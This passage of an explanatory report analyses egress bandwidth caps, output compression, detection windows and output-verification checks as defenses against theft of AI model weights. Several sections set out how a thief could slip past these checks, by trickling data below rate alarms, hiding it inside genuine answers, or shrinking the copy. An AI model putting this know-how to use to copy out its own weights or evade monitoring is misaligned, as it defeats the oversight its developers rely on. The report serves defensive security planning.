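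## How legitimate traffic limits how low the cap can be set

An AI company can't set its cap below the amount of data its customers have to receive. Suppose a data center sends out 500 GB of answers a day and stores 3 TB of weights. The lowest workable cap is 500 GB a day (46 Mb/s), and an attacker who used all of it would need six days to copy the weights. To make the theft take 30 days, the company would have to lower the cap to 100 GB a day, which would block four fifths of the answers.

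The useful number is therefore the size of the weights divided by the daily output O, which gives the days of full output that equal one copy:

days per copy = S / O

A real cap needs some headroom above the average. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average and the cap applies at every moment, the cap has to be twice the average, which shortens the six days to three. A limit on the volume in any 24 hours avoids most of this, because busy and quiet hours offset each other. The times below assume no headroom and an attacker who uses the whole cap.

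### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for Redwood Research is based on the idea that a company's best model might produce so little data over its lifetime that a cap on outgoing data could allow all of that output and still be too low to let the weights out.

If a company expects to run a model on much more text than it trained the model on, it should probably spend more on training, since a better model would improve every answer. Greenblatt therefore expected the best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Together, the two ratios limit how many tokens a model would process in use relative to its number of parameters, and so relative to its size.

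The bound is loose, since a hundred times 20 is 2,000 tokens per parameter, far above the rough equality that Greenblatt thought possible. Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty in the proposal and expected it to be higher for cheaper models, which companies keep small because they run them so much. Mixture-of-experts designs lower the ratio. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 for each active parameter but only 22 for each stored one.

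Many of the tokens a model processes also don't need to leave the data center. Most are prompt tokens, which customers already have. Hidden reasoning can stay inside too, and so can rejected drafts when the system writes several answers and sends only the best.

The text that does have to leave compresses well. Greenblatt's scheme uses a second, weaker model that the company wouldn't mind losing, with one copy inside the protected zone and one outside:

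1. The strong model writes an answer inside the protected zone.
2. The inside copy of the weak model predicts each token of the answer in turn. A method called arithmetic coding then stores the token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the weak model gave it. A token with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit, and one with 93 percent takes about 0.1 bits.
3. Only this code crosses the boundary. The outside copy makes the same predictions and uses them to turn the code back into text.

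Greenblatt hoped for an average of 0.1 bits per token but was "radically uncertain" about it. In a small test that Fabien Roger ran for the post, the compressed text took less than one bit per token. Larger models compressed better, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

### A book for everyone on Earth

To show that a cap could be feasible, Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. That is 8 × 10^14 tokens, which at 0.1 bits each take up 8 × 10^13 bits, or 10 TB.

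Greenblatt estimated the size of the weights by starting with 1 TB for a compressed GPT-4 and multiplying by ten for each generation, which gives 100 TB (10^14 bytes) for GPT-6. All those books would therefore be a tenth the size of one copy. The next table varies the compression and adds a 6 TB model, the top of the range that seemed reasonable to assume for closed models in late 2026.

| Bits per token | Data for all the books | Copies of a 100 TB model | Copies of a 6 TB model |
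| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 (plain text) | 3,600 TB | 36 | 600 |
| 16 (token numbers) | 1,600 TB | 16 | 267 |
| 1 | 100 TB | 1 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 10 TB | 0.1 | 1.7 |

So the example works only if the weights are about 100 TB and compression is well below one bit per token. OpenAI has not published the size of its GPT-6 Astra model, but 100 TB would be more than ten times the largest credible estimates for any current model. Greenblatt warned that companies might need to protect models smaller than the one in the example.

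Greenblatt chose eight billion books, or 8 × 10^14 tokens, as an obviously massive amount of text. Google may now produce that much in about six months. Its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or 46 trillion a day, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). If a tenth of those tokens are output, the API produces eight billion books' worth of text in 174 days.

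The same traffic is hard to reconcile with the economic premise. Google's API handles about three times as many tokens each day as DeepSeek used to train V3, so it would pass a hundred times that number in 32 days. These figures come from two different companies, and Google spreads its traffic over several models and may train on much more text. Even so, processing "an order of magnitude or two" more tokens than the training set now seems to take weeks or months of use rather than a model's lifetime.

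Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that the strong version of the proposal is true, in which a company could fairly cheaply ensure that attackers would have to defeat the data center's physical security to get the weights out. Greenblatt gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that serious work on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense, even without strong guarantees. Greenblatt was not a security expert and had not had experts review the post. Anthropic's egress limits are some evidence for the weaker claim, but Anthropic has not said that it compresses outputs to tighten them.

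### One day of output

One estimate from early 2026 puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, so a copy of a 1 TB model would be about the same size as one day of output.

The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. It counts half of those tokens as output and assumes that OpenAI produces four times as much output. It also contains an arithmetic error, because a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each take up 2 TB, not 500 GB. Correcting this gives 4 TB of OpenAI output a day, so one copy of the weights would take six hours. However, output probably makes up less than half of the tokens. If it were a tenth, OpenAI's output would be 0.8 TB a day, and the two errors would nearly cancel.

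A similar estimate for Google starts from the roughly 1 quadrillion tokens a month it was processing in July 2025. If 10 percent of those are output and each takes 2 bytes, Google sends out 200 TB a month, or 6.7 TB a day. If that is spread over ten sites, each sends about 700 GB a day, and a 1 TB model would equal a day and a half of one site's output.

### The same estimates with newer traffic

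By October 2025, Google's monthly total had risen from 980 trillion to 1.3 quadrillion tokens. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real usage. The total therefore substantially overstates outgoing traffic, because it includes long documents that a model reads and long chains of reasoning that users never see.

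The figure for Google's API is more recent. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, including a 40 percent increase in the last three months. OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer count. The table assumes that 10 percent of tokens are output, that each token takes 2 bytes, and that a 3 TB model is served from ten sites. The two rows marked "projected" are guesses. One assumes that Google's API still accounts for 23 percent of Google's total, as it did in 2025, and the other assumes that OpenAI's API grew as fast as Google's.

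| Traffic | Tokens per day | Output per day | Days per copy, one site | Time per copy, all ten sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google total, July 2025 | 33 trillion | 6.7 TB | 4.5 | 11 hours |
| Google total, October 2025 | 43 trillion | 8.7 TB | 3.5 | 8 hours |
| Google API, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 9.2 TB | 3.3 | 8 hours |
| Google total, October 2026 (projected) | 198 trillion | 40 TB | 0.8 | 2 hours |
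| OpenAI API, October 2026 (projected) | 39 trillion | 7.9 TB | 3.8 | 9 hours |

ChatGPT's output comes on top of OpenAI's API traffic. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. If they averaged one 500-word answer a day, ChatGPT would add 1.6 TB a day at 2 bytes per token. This seems small next to the API traffic, but the average is a guess, and heavy users could easily make it several times higher.

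None of the three assumptions behind the table is well established, and each can change the answer a lot. The next table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the October 2026 figure for Google's API.

| Assumption changed | Output per site per day | Days per copy (3 TB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (2 bytes, 10 percent output, ten sites) | 0.92 TB | 3.3 |
| 4.5 bytes per token | 2.1 TB | 1.4 |
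| 3 percent output | 0.28 TB | 11 |
| 50 percent output | 4.6 TB | 0.7 |
| One site | 9.2 TB | 0.3 |
| 30 sites | 0.31 TB | 9.8 |

A token takes roughly two bytes if the server sends its number in the model's vocabulary, or about 4.5 bytes as ordinary text. The traffic that reaches a customer is often much larger, because an API that streams an answer piece by piece wraps each piece in labels and formatting that can take 200 bytes or more. A company can avoid counting this wrapping against the cap by adding it on separate servers that have no access to the weights.

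The share of output is the least certain of the three. Coding agents repeatedly send a model the same long files and histories, which lowers that share. Most token counts include hidden reasoning as output, so the share that has to leave is even lower. If three of every four tokens a model writes are reasoning that stays inside, the estimate rises from 3.3 days to 13.

The gain from having more sites disappears if an attacker compromises all of them. With all ten, the answer is eight hours.

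### Images, voice and video

Text is tiny compared with other kinds of output. These are typical sizes for compressed files:

| Output | Size | Equivalent number of 500-word answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500-word answer | 3 KB | 1 |
| One minute of speech at 24 kilobits per second | 180 KB | 60 |
| One image | 1 MB | about 330 |
| Ten seconds of video at 5 Mb/s | 6.25 MB | about 2,100 |

If a tenth of OpenAI's weekly users asked for one image each day, the images would total 120 TB a day. This is more than ten times the projected text output of its API, and a cap high enough to allow it would let an attacker exfiltrate a 3 TB model in 36 minutes. If one user in a hundred asked for a ten-second video, that would add another 75 TB.

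The cap has to allow for images, video and audio only if they leave from servers that hold the language model's weights. If a separate model generates the images or video, the language model only has to send it a short text description, and the large files can leave from other servers. Speech works the same way if the text crosses the boundary and a small voice model outside converts it to audio.

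The cap is harder to set low for a model that generates images itself, but many such models first produce an image as a sequence of tokens, which a much smaller program turns into pixels. If that program runs outside the boundary and an image takes 1,000 tokens at 2 bytes each, only 2 KB has to cross the boundary instead of 1 MB. If a company puts the boundary around the whole service rather than just the machines with the weights, the full 1 MB has to cross it.

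### How far the text can shrink

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how well chatbot text compresses. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. The paper reports compression ratios, meaning the compressed size divided by the size of the uncompressed token numbers, so a ratio of 0.1 means the data shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

On real conversations from a public dataset, arithmetic coding with a small open model, Mistral 7B, reached a compression ratio of 0.18 (lower is better), compared with 0.77 for gzip, a standard compression program. The researchers then trained ten small adapters for Mistral, each on conversations about a different kind of subject, such as code or philosophy. Using the right adapter halved the ratio to 0.09. In practice, the system has to choose the adapter before it sees the answer, and when it chose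 from the prompt alone, the ratio was 0.10.

These methods reproduce the text exactly, but customers usually want a good answer rather than one exact wording. The researchers therefore also asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. On competition mathematics problems, choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered the ratio to 0.034. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, but their characters were harder to predict, so the compressed size only halved.

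In the most extreme method, Claude Haiku, a smaller model outside the protected zone, attempts a problem and then asks Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus's answers take ten bits. Haiku's questions don't have to cross the boundary, because Opus's side can reproduce them by running its own copy of Haiku. The ten bits are between 0.0006 and 0.0037 times the size of a full answer from Opus.

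The days added in the table are relative to a 1 TB model and 1 TB of output a day. The last column uses a 3 TB model and the 9.2 TB a day estimated for Google's API.

| What leaves | Ratio | Days per copy (1 TB a day) | Days added | Time per copy (9.2 TB a day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token numbers | 1 | 1 | | 8 hours |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.18 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 days |
| With an adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 3.3 days |
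| With the right adapter | 0.09 | 11 | 10 | 3.6 days |
| Short rewrites (mathematics) | 0.034 | 29 | 28 | 9.6 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0037 to 0.0006 | 270 to 1,667 | 269 to 1,666 | 88 to 543 days |

Compressing legitimate traffic makes exfiltration take longer only if the company then lowers the cap. If the company leaves the cap alone, the time per copy does not change, and an attacker has more spare capacity to use.

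The last row is not yet usable for a real service. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, the ten answers let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. The 72 percent comes from only 12 problems. Opus also saw the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not in real use. Much of the improvement did not come from Opus. On grade-school mathematics, Haiku fixed 19 percent of its failures by answering its own questions, compared with 23 percent with Opus's help.

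A compression method that works for only some requests helps much less than its best ratio suggests, because the remaining traffic makes up most of the total. If ten-bit answers were good enough for 30 percent of requests and the rest compressed to 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.063. One copy of the weights would then equal 16 days of output, compared with several years if ten-bit answers were good enough for every request.

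The exact methods are closer to practical use. With the 0.10 ratio, one of Google's ten sites would send 92 GB a day instead of 920 GB, so a cap with no headroom could make a 3 TB model take about a month to copy. But decoding fails if the two copies of the weak model produce even slightly different numbers, which often happens on different machines. Rinberg and colleagues restart the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they consider the general problem unsolved. The company would also have to run the weak model on both sides of the boundary for every token it serves.

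Packet headers add further overhead when messages are small. Greenblatt suggested sending ten tokens at a time from 128 conversations at once, so that customers could still watch their answers appear. At 0.1 bits per token, such a message holds 16 bytes of compressed text, less than a third of the usual 52 bytes of headers. Greenblatt therefore assumed a purpose-built protocol. With the measured compression, the same message would hold about 220 bytes, so the headers would matter less.

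With an adapter chosen from the prompt, the compressed text averaged about 1.4 bits per token, 14 times what Greenblatt hoped for. At that rate, the books for everyone on Earth would take up 140 TB, more than the imagined 100 TB model. Greenblatt's scheme requires a compressor trained to imitate the models that wrote the text. Mistral was not trained this way, so a company could probably compress the text further.

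### Limits for internal use

A company that uses a model only for its own research can set a far lower cap. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 720 KB of text. A thousand researchers could therefore read at most 0.72 GB a day, and exfiltrating 3 TB at that rate would take more than 11 years. Even with a cap of 10 GB a day, nearly 14 times what the researchers could read, a thief would need 300 days.

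*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed public requirement for such a cap. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, where a model may be more valuable for internal use than as a product. The draft therefore requires the whole network for these models to be cut off from the outside, so the public could not use them over the internet.

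The machines in that network with access to the weights are in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. Control SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. The draft doesn't set a rate, so companies have to work one out from the size of the model and the attackers they expect. Anything too large for the limit, such as a copy of the weights for another site, has to travel on encrypted storage devices. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

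The draft's main assumption is that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the company needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the outputs small, including removing the model's reasoning from its responses, summarizing results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The strong model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

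Automated research could make the assumption false, because AI agents are not limited by human reading speed. In the draft's design, AI-run experiments run outside the enclaves, so the model's code and commands have to cross the boundary. Suppose 100,000 agents each write a million tokens a day. As plain text, that is 450 GB a day, so 3 TB of weights would equal less than a week of output. If the company let only 2 percent of that text out, the outgoing text would fall to 9 GB a day, and one copy of the weights would equal 333 days of it. A cap for internal use can therefore be very strict, but for a company with many agents, how strict depends on how much of their work stays inside the enclaves.

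### Output is growing faster than weights

Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, while the weights of the largest open models have grown about 1.4-fold a year. If the amount of data that has to leave grew as fast as the traffic, the number of days of output equal in size to one copy of the weights would shrink by a factor of 3.3 a year. That growth would cancel the tenfold saving from the best exact compression in just under two years. Even if weights grew 2.15-fold a year, the high case for model growth, the number of days would halve each year.

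The output that has to leave is probably growing more slowly than the token counts, because agents read and reason much more than they send. There are no public figures on this, but a company could settle it quickly from its own traffic records. Growth of 4.6 times a year also can't go on for long without an enormous expansion in computing power, but even if it slowed to doubling each year, it would still be faster than the recent growth in the size of the weights.

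Company-wide totals can also overstate the traffic of the model that most needs protection. Greenblatt's argument concerned only a company's best model, and if that model produces a tenth of all output, its servers need only a tenth of the cap. A lower cap is possible only if the model has its own servers and its own weights. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 presumably produces little output, but if it shares its weights with Fable 5, the cap must also allow for Fable 5's traffic.

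## Whether the transfer takes longer than detection and response

The detection window, D, is the sum of the two times defenders need:

D = time to notice + time to stop

If the transfer time T is longer than the detection and response time D, the thief gets only a fraction D / T of the weights; otherwise, the thief gets all of them. Anthropic's stated aim of making it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone notices amounts to making T longer than the detection part of D.

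### When each clock starts

The time to notice starts when the first byte of weights leaves, which is also when T starts. It ends when a person or an automatic system recognizes the traffic as a possible theft. The time to stop runs from that moment until no link is carrying weights.

Suppose a thief starts copying a 2 TB model at 2 a.m. on Monday. An alarm goes off at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, analysts take six hours to rule out a fault or a backup, and getting permission to cut the connection takes another two. Detection and response (D) therefore take 56 hours. Under a cap of 100 Mb/s, the transfer takes 44 hours and finishes before the alarm. Under a cap of 50 Mb/s, it would take 89 hours, so the defenders stop it after 63 percent of the weights have been copied.

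The time to notice lasts until someone acts on the evidence in a log. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, describes many cases in which the logs contained signs of an attack, but security teams were slow to see them because they had to piece the data together from separate systems. The time to stop also depends on people. Disconnecting a link takes seconds, but if the link also carries the model's answers to customers, someone has to decide to interrupt the service. A company can shorten this delay by agreeing in advance who may make that decision and on what evidence.

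Most published statistics measure detection time from when the intruder first gets in, rather than from when the transfer starts. If a thief needs ten days to reach the weights and defenders discover the intrusion on day 14, the statistics show 14 days, but the time to notice the transfer is only four. If they discover it on day nine, the transfer never begins.

### Too fast to stop, or too slow to matter

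Rinberg and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on verifying a model's outputs, divide thefts into three groups by speed:

- **Fast:** the theft is over before people can intervene.
- **Intermediate:** it takes days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to notice and stop it.
- **Slow:** it takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth having.

The paper does not set exact boundaries for fast and slow thefts. With boundaries at one day and 90 days, stealing a 2 TB model would be fast at any rate above 185 Mb/s and slow at any rate below 2.1 Mb/s.

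A cap is mainly useful for turning a fast theft into an intermediate one. Few companies with many customers could set the cap low enough to make the theft slow, so the rest need other measures to do that, such as monitoring that limits the thief to a small share of the link's bandwidth.

The boundaries also depend on how quickly the defender can respond and what the thief wants the model for. An automatic system that cuts the link within a minute can stop a five-minute transfer, which no human team could do. If the transfer takes two years, a competitor probably has little use for the outdated model. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so two years later, so a slow theft of that model is harmless only if by then the same help is available elsewhere or defenses against such weapons have improved.

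### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The figure comes from more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies call in after a break-in.

Detection time varies a lot with who discovers the intruder. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the company itself found the first evidence in 52 percent of cases, after about nine days. When outsiders had to tell the company, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. In another 14 percent of cases the attackers announced themselves, which is common when they want a ransom.

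Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to devices such as network equipment. Many companies kept logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered these intruders, they could no longer tell how the intruders had got in.

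In IBM's annual study of data breaches, companies took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 days in total, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. This is far above Mandiant's 14 days partly because it is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up. It also includes the time taken to contain the breach, which dwell time does not, and the two studies cover different companies.

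Attackers have become quicker to start taking data. Palo Alto Networks reports 72 minutes from first access to exfiltration in "the fastest cases". Sivesind (2026) explains in *The Machine-Speed Mandate* that this describes the fastest quarter of intrusions, for which the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier. Some simulated attacks with AI assistance took 25 minutes to reach that point. All these times end when the data starts to leave, so they exclude the transfer itself. They suggest that defenders shouldn't rely on having days between the break-in and the start of the transfer, although a well-protected store of weights should take longer to reach than an ordinary company's files.

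An alleged theft from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin suggests that even a very large transfer can go unnoticed. According to Security Magazine, the person claiming responsibility said the transfer took about six months. The dataset allegedly contains more than 10 petabytes, which implies an average rate of about 5 Gb/s. At that rate, transferring 2 TB would take less than an hour. Egypt Independent reported that experts who reviewed samples and spoke to the alleged hacker said the data seemed to have been taken over several months without detection. The six-month figure is the alleged hacker's own account. The center also has more than 6,000 clients, so large outgoing transfers may have been normal there.

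### Why a weight store may be different

Company-wide median dwell times could overstate how long an intruder would go undetected in a store of weights. Mandiant links the long dwell times to devices that lack standard monitoring, such as network equipment at the edge of a company's systems. A company that keeps its weights in a closed zone with a few known exits can watch every exit. The traffic is also easier to judge than an office network's because, as Brown and colleagues point out, an inference server does a single task and sends its answers in a consistent format. But they add that the load on such servers varies a lot, which could hide an intruder's activity.

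The medians could also understate how long an attacker would have. Half of all intrusions last longer than the median, and the data leave out intrusions that are never discovered. A weight thief probably resembles a spy more than a ransomware gang, so 122 days may be a better guide than 14. Dwell time also excludes the time defenders need to stop an intrusion after discovering it.

A company would do better to measure its own D than to borrow these figures. Mandiant recommends that companies have a red team, testers who imitate attackers, carry out realistic attacks and time how long the security staff take to detect and respond. For weights, the testers could send out worthless data at various speeds. This would measure the whole window, including the delay in getting permission to cut the link, but not how the staff would handle a method the testers did not think of.

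### The cap a window requires

Substituting T = S / (k × f × R) into T ≥ D gives the highest cap that leaves defenders enough time:

R ≤ S / (k × f × D)

For a 2 TB model and a window of 14 days, with k and f equal to 1:

R ≤ 16 trillion bits / 1,209,600 seconds ≈ 13.2 million bits per second

That is 13.2 Mb/s, or 143 GB a day. The table gives the cap for other windows, treating the published figures as values of D.

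| Window | Where the figure comes from | Highest cap for 2 TB | Volume per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 days | Median when the company finds the intruder itself | 20.6 Mb/s | 222 GB |
| 14 days | Median for all intrusions | 13.2 Mb/s | 143 GB |
| 25 days | Median when outsiders report the intruder | 7.4 Mb/s | 80 GB |
| 122 days | Median for espionage | 1.5 Mb/s | 16 GB |
| 247 days | Mean time to identify and contain a breach | 0.75 Mb/s | 8.1 GB |
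| 393 days | Mean for BRICKSTORM cases | 0.47 Mb/s | 5.1 GB |

Only the 247-day figure includes the time taken to stop an intrusion after detecting it. Transfer rates at exactly these caps would also let the last byte leave just as the defenders cut the link, so a company that wants to lose at most half the weights has to halve the caps.

If the thief can halve the size of the copy, the cap for a 14-day window falls from 13.2 to 6.6 Mb/s. If monitoring limits the thief to a tenth of the link's capacity, the cap rises from 13.2 to 132 Mb/s.

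A company whose customers need more data than the cap allows has to work the other way and calculate how quickly it must respond:

D ≤ S / (k × f × R)

If a thief could use all of a service's sites and its full cap, a service with the 9.2 TB of daily text estimated for Google's API would have to stop the theft of a 2 TB model within 5.2 hours. If the service compressed its text tenfold and lowered the cap to match, it would have 2.2 days. Both times are much shorter than any of the published medians, so a company of that size would have to respond far faster than usual or limit the thief to a small share of its traffic.

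### A constant chance of detection each day

So far D has been a fixed number, but in practice defenders may get lucky on the first day or miss the theft for a year. Brown and colleagues therefore give the defender a constant probability p of detecting the thief on any given day. A theft that takes T days succeeds only if the defender misses it every day:

probability of success = (1 − p)^T

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 TB). The thief controls 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users. In the text-only case, each account receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits, and a tenth of that can carry stolen data:

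240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits per day

At this rate, a full copy takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. A copy 32 times smaller, which Brown and colleagues describe as extreme compression, takes 188 days. They set p, the daily chance that the transfer is stopped, at 0.1 percent, so the full copy has a 0.2 percent chance of getting out and the smaller one has an 83 percent chance.

The same calculation for their other cases shows how much the type of output matters. Each row adds to the one above it.

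| Daily output per user | Full copy | Chance of success | Copy 32 times smaller | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | 99.98% |
| Plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 99.98% | 7 minutes | Over 99.99% |

The 83 percent depends heavily on p, for which Brown and colleagues give little support. They call the value highly situational and reason that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. If p is 0.1 percent, half of all thieves would still be undetected after 693 days, which is longer than even the BRICKSTORM average. The dwell times above imply higher values, though they come from whole companies and count from the break-in:

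| Time to discovery | Implied p per day | Success of a 188-day theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 14 days | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| Median of 122 days | 0.57% | 34% |
| Mean of 393 days | 0.25% | 62% |
| Median of 693 days (Brown and colleagues) | 0.1% | 83% |

A thief as easy to detect as a typical intruder would almost certainly fail, while one as careful as a typical spy would succeed about a third of the time.

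Under this model, a median is also a weak basis for a cap. If the median is 14 days, a thief's chance of lasting halves every 14 days, to 50 percent at 14 days and 25 percent at 28. It falls to 5 percent only after about 60 days, close to the two-month standard in *AI 2027*. For a 2 TB model, a cap based on 60 days would be 3.1 Mb/s, compared with 13.2 Mb/s for one based on the median.

The formula assumes that detection ends the theft at once. If stopping it takes L days, the thief only has to stay hidden until L days before the end, so the probability of success becomes (1 − p)^(T − L). If L is 64 days, as in IBM's study, the 188-day theft would succeed 88 percent of the time instead of 83. With a p of 4.8 percent, its chance would still be small, but it would rise more than 20-fold, from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. If T is shorter than L, the thief is certain to succeed, however good the alarms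 are.

### When speed raises the risk

With a constant p, a thief should always transfer the weights as fast as possible, since every extra day is another chance to get caught. That is hard to believe, because a faster transfer is usually easier to detect. Brown and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model.

The simplest correction makes the daily risk proportional to the rate. If the thief takes r bits a day and the daily risk is c × r, with c a constant, then copying V bits takes V / r days and the risks add up to:

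c × r × V / r = c × V

The rate cancels out, so the total risk depends only on how much the thief takes. Here is the smaller copy again, with different numbers of accounts:

| Accounts | Transfer time | Success if p is always 0.1% | p if proportional to rate | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 1,875 days | 15% | 0.01% | 83% |
| 200,000 | 188 days | 83% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 2,000,000 | 19 days | 98% | 1% | 83% |

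In this situation, neither hurrying nor waiting helps a thief, but shrinking the copy does, because it reduces V. Lowering the cap would reduce the chance of success only by ruling out thefts too fast for anyone to stop and by making others so slow that the model is outdated by the time they finish.

The daily risk of detection need not be proportional to the transfer rate. If it rises with the square of the rate, going ten times slower cuts the total risk to a tenth, but if it rises only with the square root, going ten times slower makes the total risk about three times higher. The thief's best speed therefore depends on the defender's alarms, which the thief may be able to learn about from inside.

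A thief can avoid an alarm that checks only the transfer rate by copying the weights slowly. Suppose a service normally sends 500 GB a day, with random variation of about 25 GB, and an alarm goes off on any day with 600 GB or more. A thief who adds 20 GB a day will probably never set it off and will have a 2 TB model in 100 days.

An alarm on cumulative volume can catch this thief. After n days, the theft has added 20 × n GB to the total, while the normal random variation in the total is only 25 × √n GB if the days vary independently. The theft is smaller than that variation on the first day, but by day 25 it reaches 500 GB, four times the variation of 125 GB. At that point the thief still has three quarters of the weights left to transfer.

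The cumulative count should run for as long as the model is worth stealing, which may well be longer than the 90 days that many companies keep their logs. If the count reset each month and the alarm were set at 700 GB, the thief could take 600 GB a month indefinitely without triggering it.

Growth in ordinary traffic is a harder problem. Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in a year, or about 0.4 percent a day. A service growing that fast from 500 GB a day would send about 21 GB a day more after ten days, as much as the thief adds. Comparing traffic with last month's average would therefore not work well, and it would be better to compare the bytes that leave with the number of tokens that customers requested and the model wrote. Rinberg and colleagues propose a related rule, under which no message can leave an inference server unless it answers an incoming one.

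Neither kind of volume alarm detects data hidden inside genuine answers, because those answers can be normal in size and number. A defender has to examine the answers themselves to limit that kind of theft.

### Checking answers against the model

Rinberg and colleagues propose doing this by having a second computer repeat some of the model's work. The check relies on the seed, a number that determines the random choices the model makes when picking words.

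1. A server between the model and the customers logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them with the same seeds.
3. It compares each token with what the trusted copy would have written and flags those that are too unlikely.

The two copies do not always agree, because small rounding differences between computers can change a token. The check has to tolerate these differences, and this tolerance sets the limit on how much a thief can send unnoticed. If the check accepts A different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂(A) bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 percent of positions. If there were always two acceptable tokens at those positions, the average capacity would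 be 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1 percent of the roughly 16 bits a token can carry without any check.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen family. They gave the models 500 prompts from real conversations and let them write up to 500 tokens for each. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the usable share to less than 0.5 percent. A 1 TB model behind a link that carries 1,000 GB a day would then take more than 200 days to steal instead of about one. (The paper writes "1000Gb", but 1,000 gigabits a day would already mean eight days without the check.)

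This limit applies however the thief hides the data. It assumes the thief can use every acceptable token perfectly, so a real theft would probably be slower. It can be combined with a limit on the number of accounts. The next table compares the published values of f for a 1 TB model and 1 TB of output a day. The last row is only a rough figure because it multiplies the assumptions of the two papers, which measure the share of an answer slightly differently.

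| What the thief can use | f | Full copy | Copy 32 times smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole link | 1 | 1 day | 45 minutes |
| A tenth of every answer | 0.1 | 10 days | 7.5 hours |
| Every answer, with checks | 0.005 | 200 days | 6.3 days |
| A tenth of each answer to 0.2% of accounts | 0.0002 | 14 years | 156 days |
| 0.2% of accounts, with checks | 0.00001 | 274 years | 8.6 years |

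If the thief can compress the weights by a factor of 32, the theft would take less than a week instead of 200 days, so the check alone does not guarantee that it will be slow. Combining the check with a strict limit on accounts would guarantee that the theft is slow, even with the compressed weights.

Repeating the work takes less computation than doing it the first time, because the verification server only has to read finished answers, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing them, and it needs only a sample. If 1 percent of messages contain stolen data, checking 460 random messages gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and checking 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100. At 1 TB a day and 2 KB per message, the larger sample is 0.0025 percent of a day's traffic.

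False alarms could be a bigger problem. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10^-2 (1 percent), but its introduction gives 10^-2 percent (0.01 percent). At 1 percent, an honest 500-token answer would contain five flagged tokens on average, while at 0.01 percent only about one such answer in 20 would contain any. Either way, staff could not investigate every flag, so they would have to look for accounts or machines with unusually many. The paper does not settle how to combine the flags.

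There are several reasons to be cautious about applying the 0.5 percent to a frontier model:

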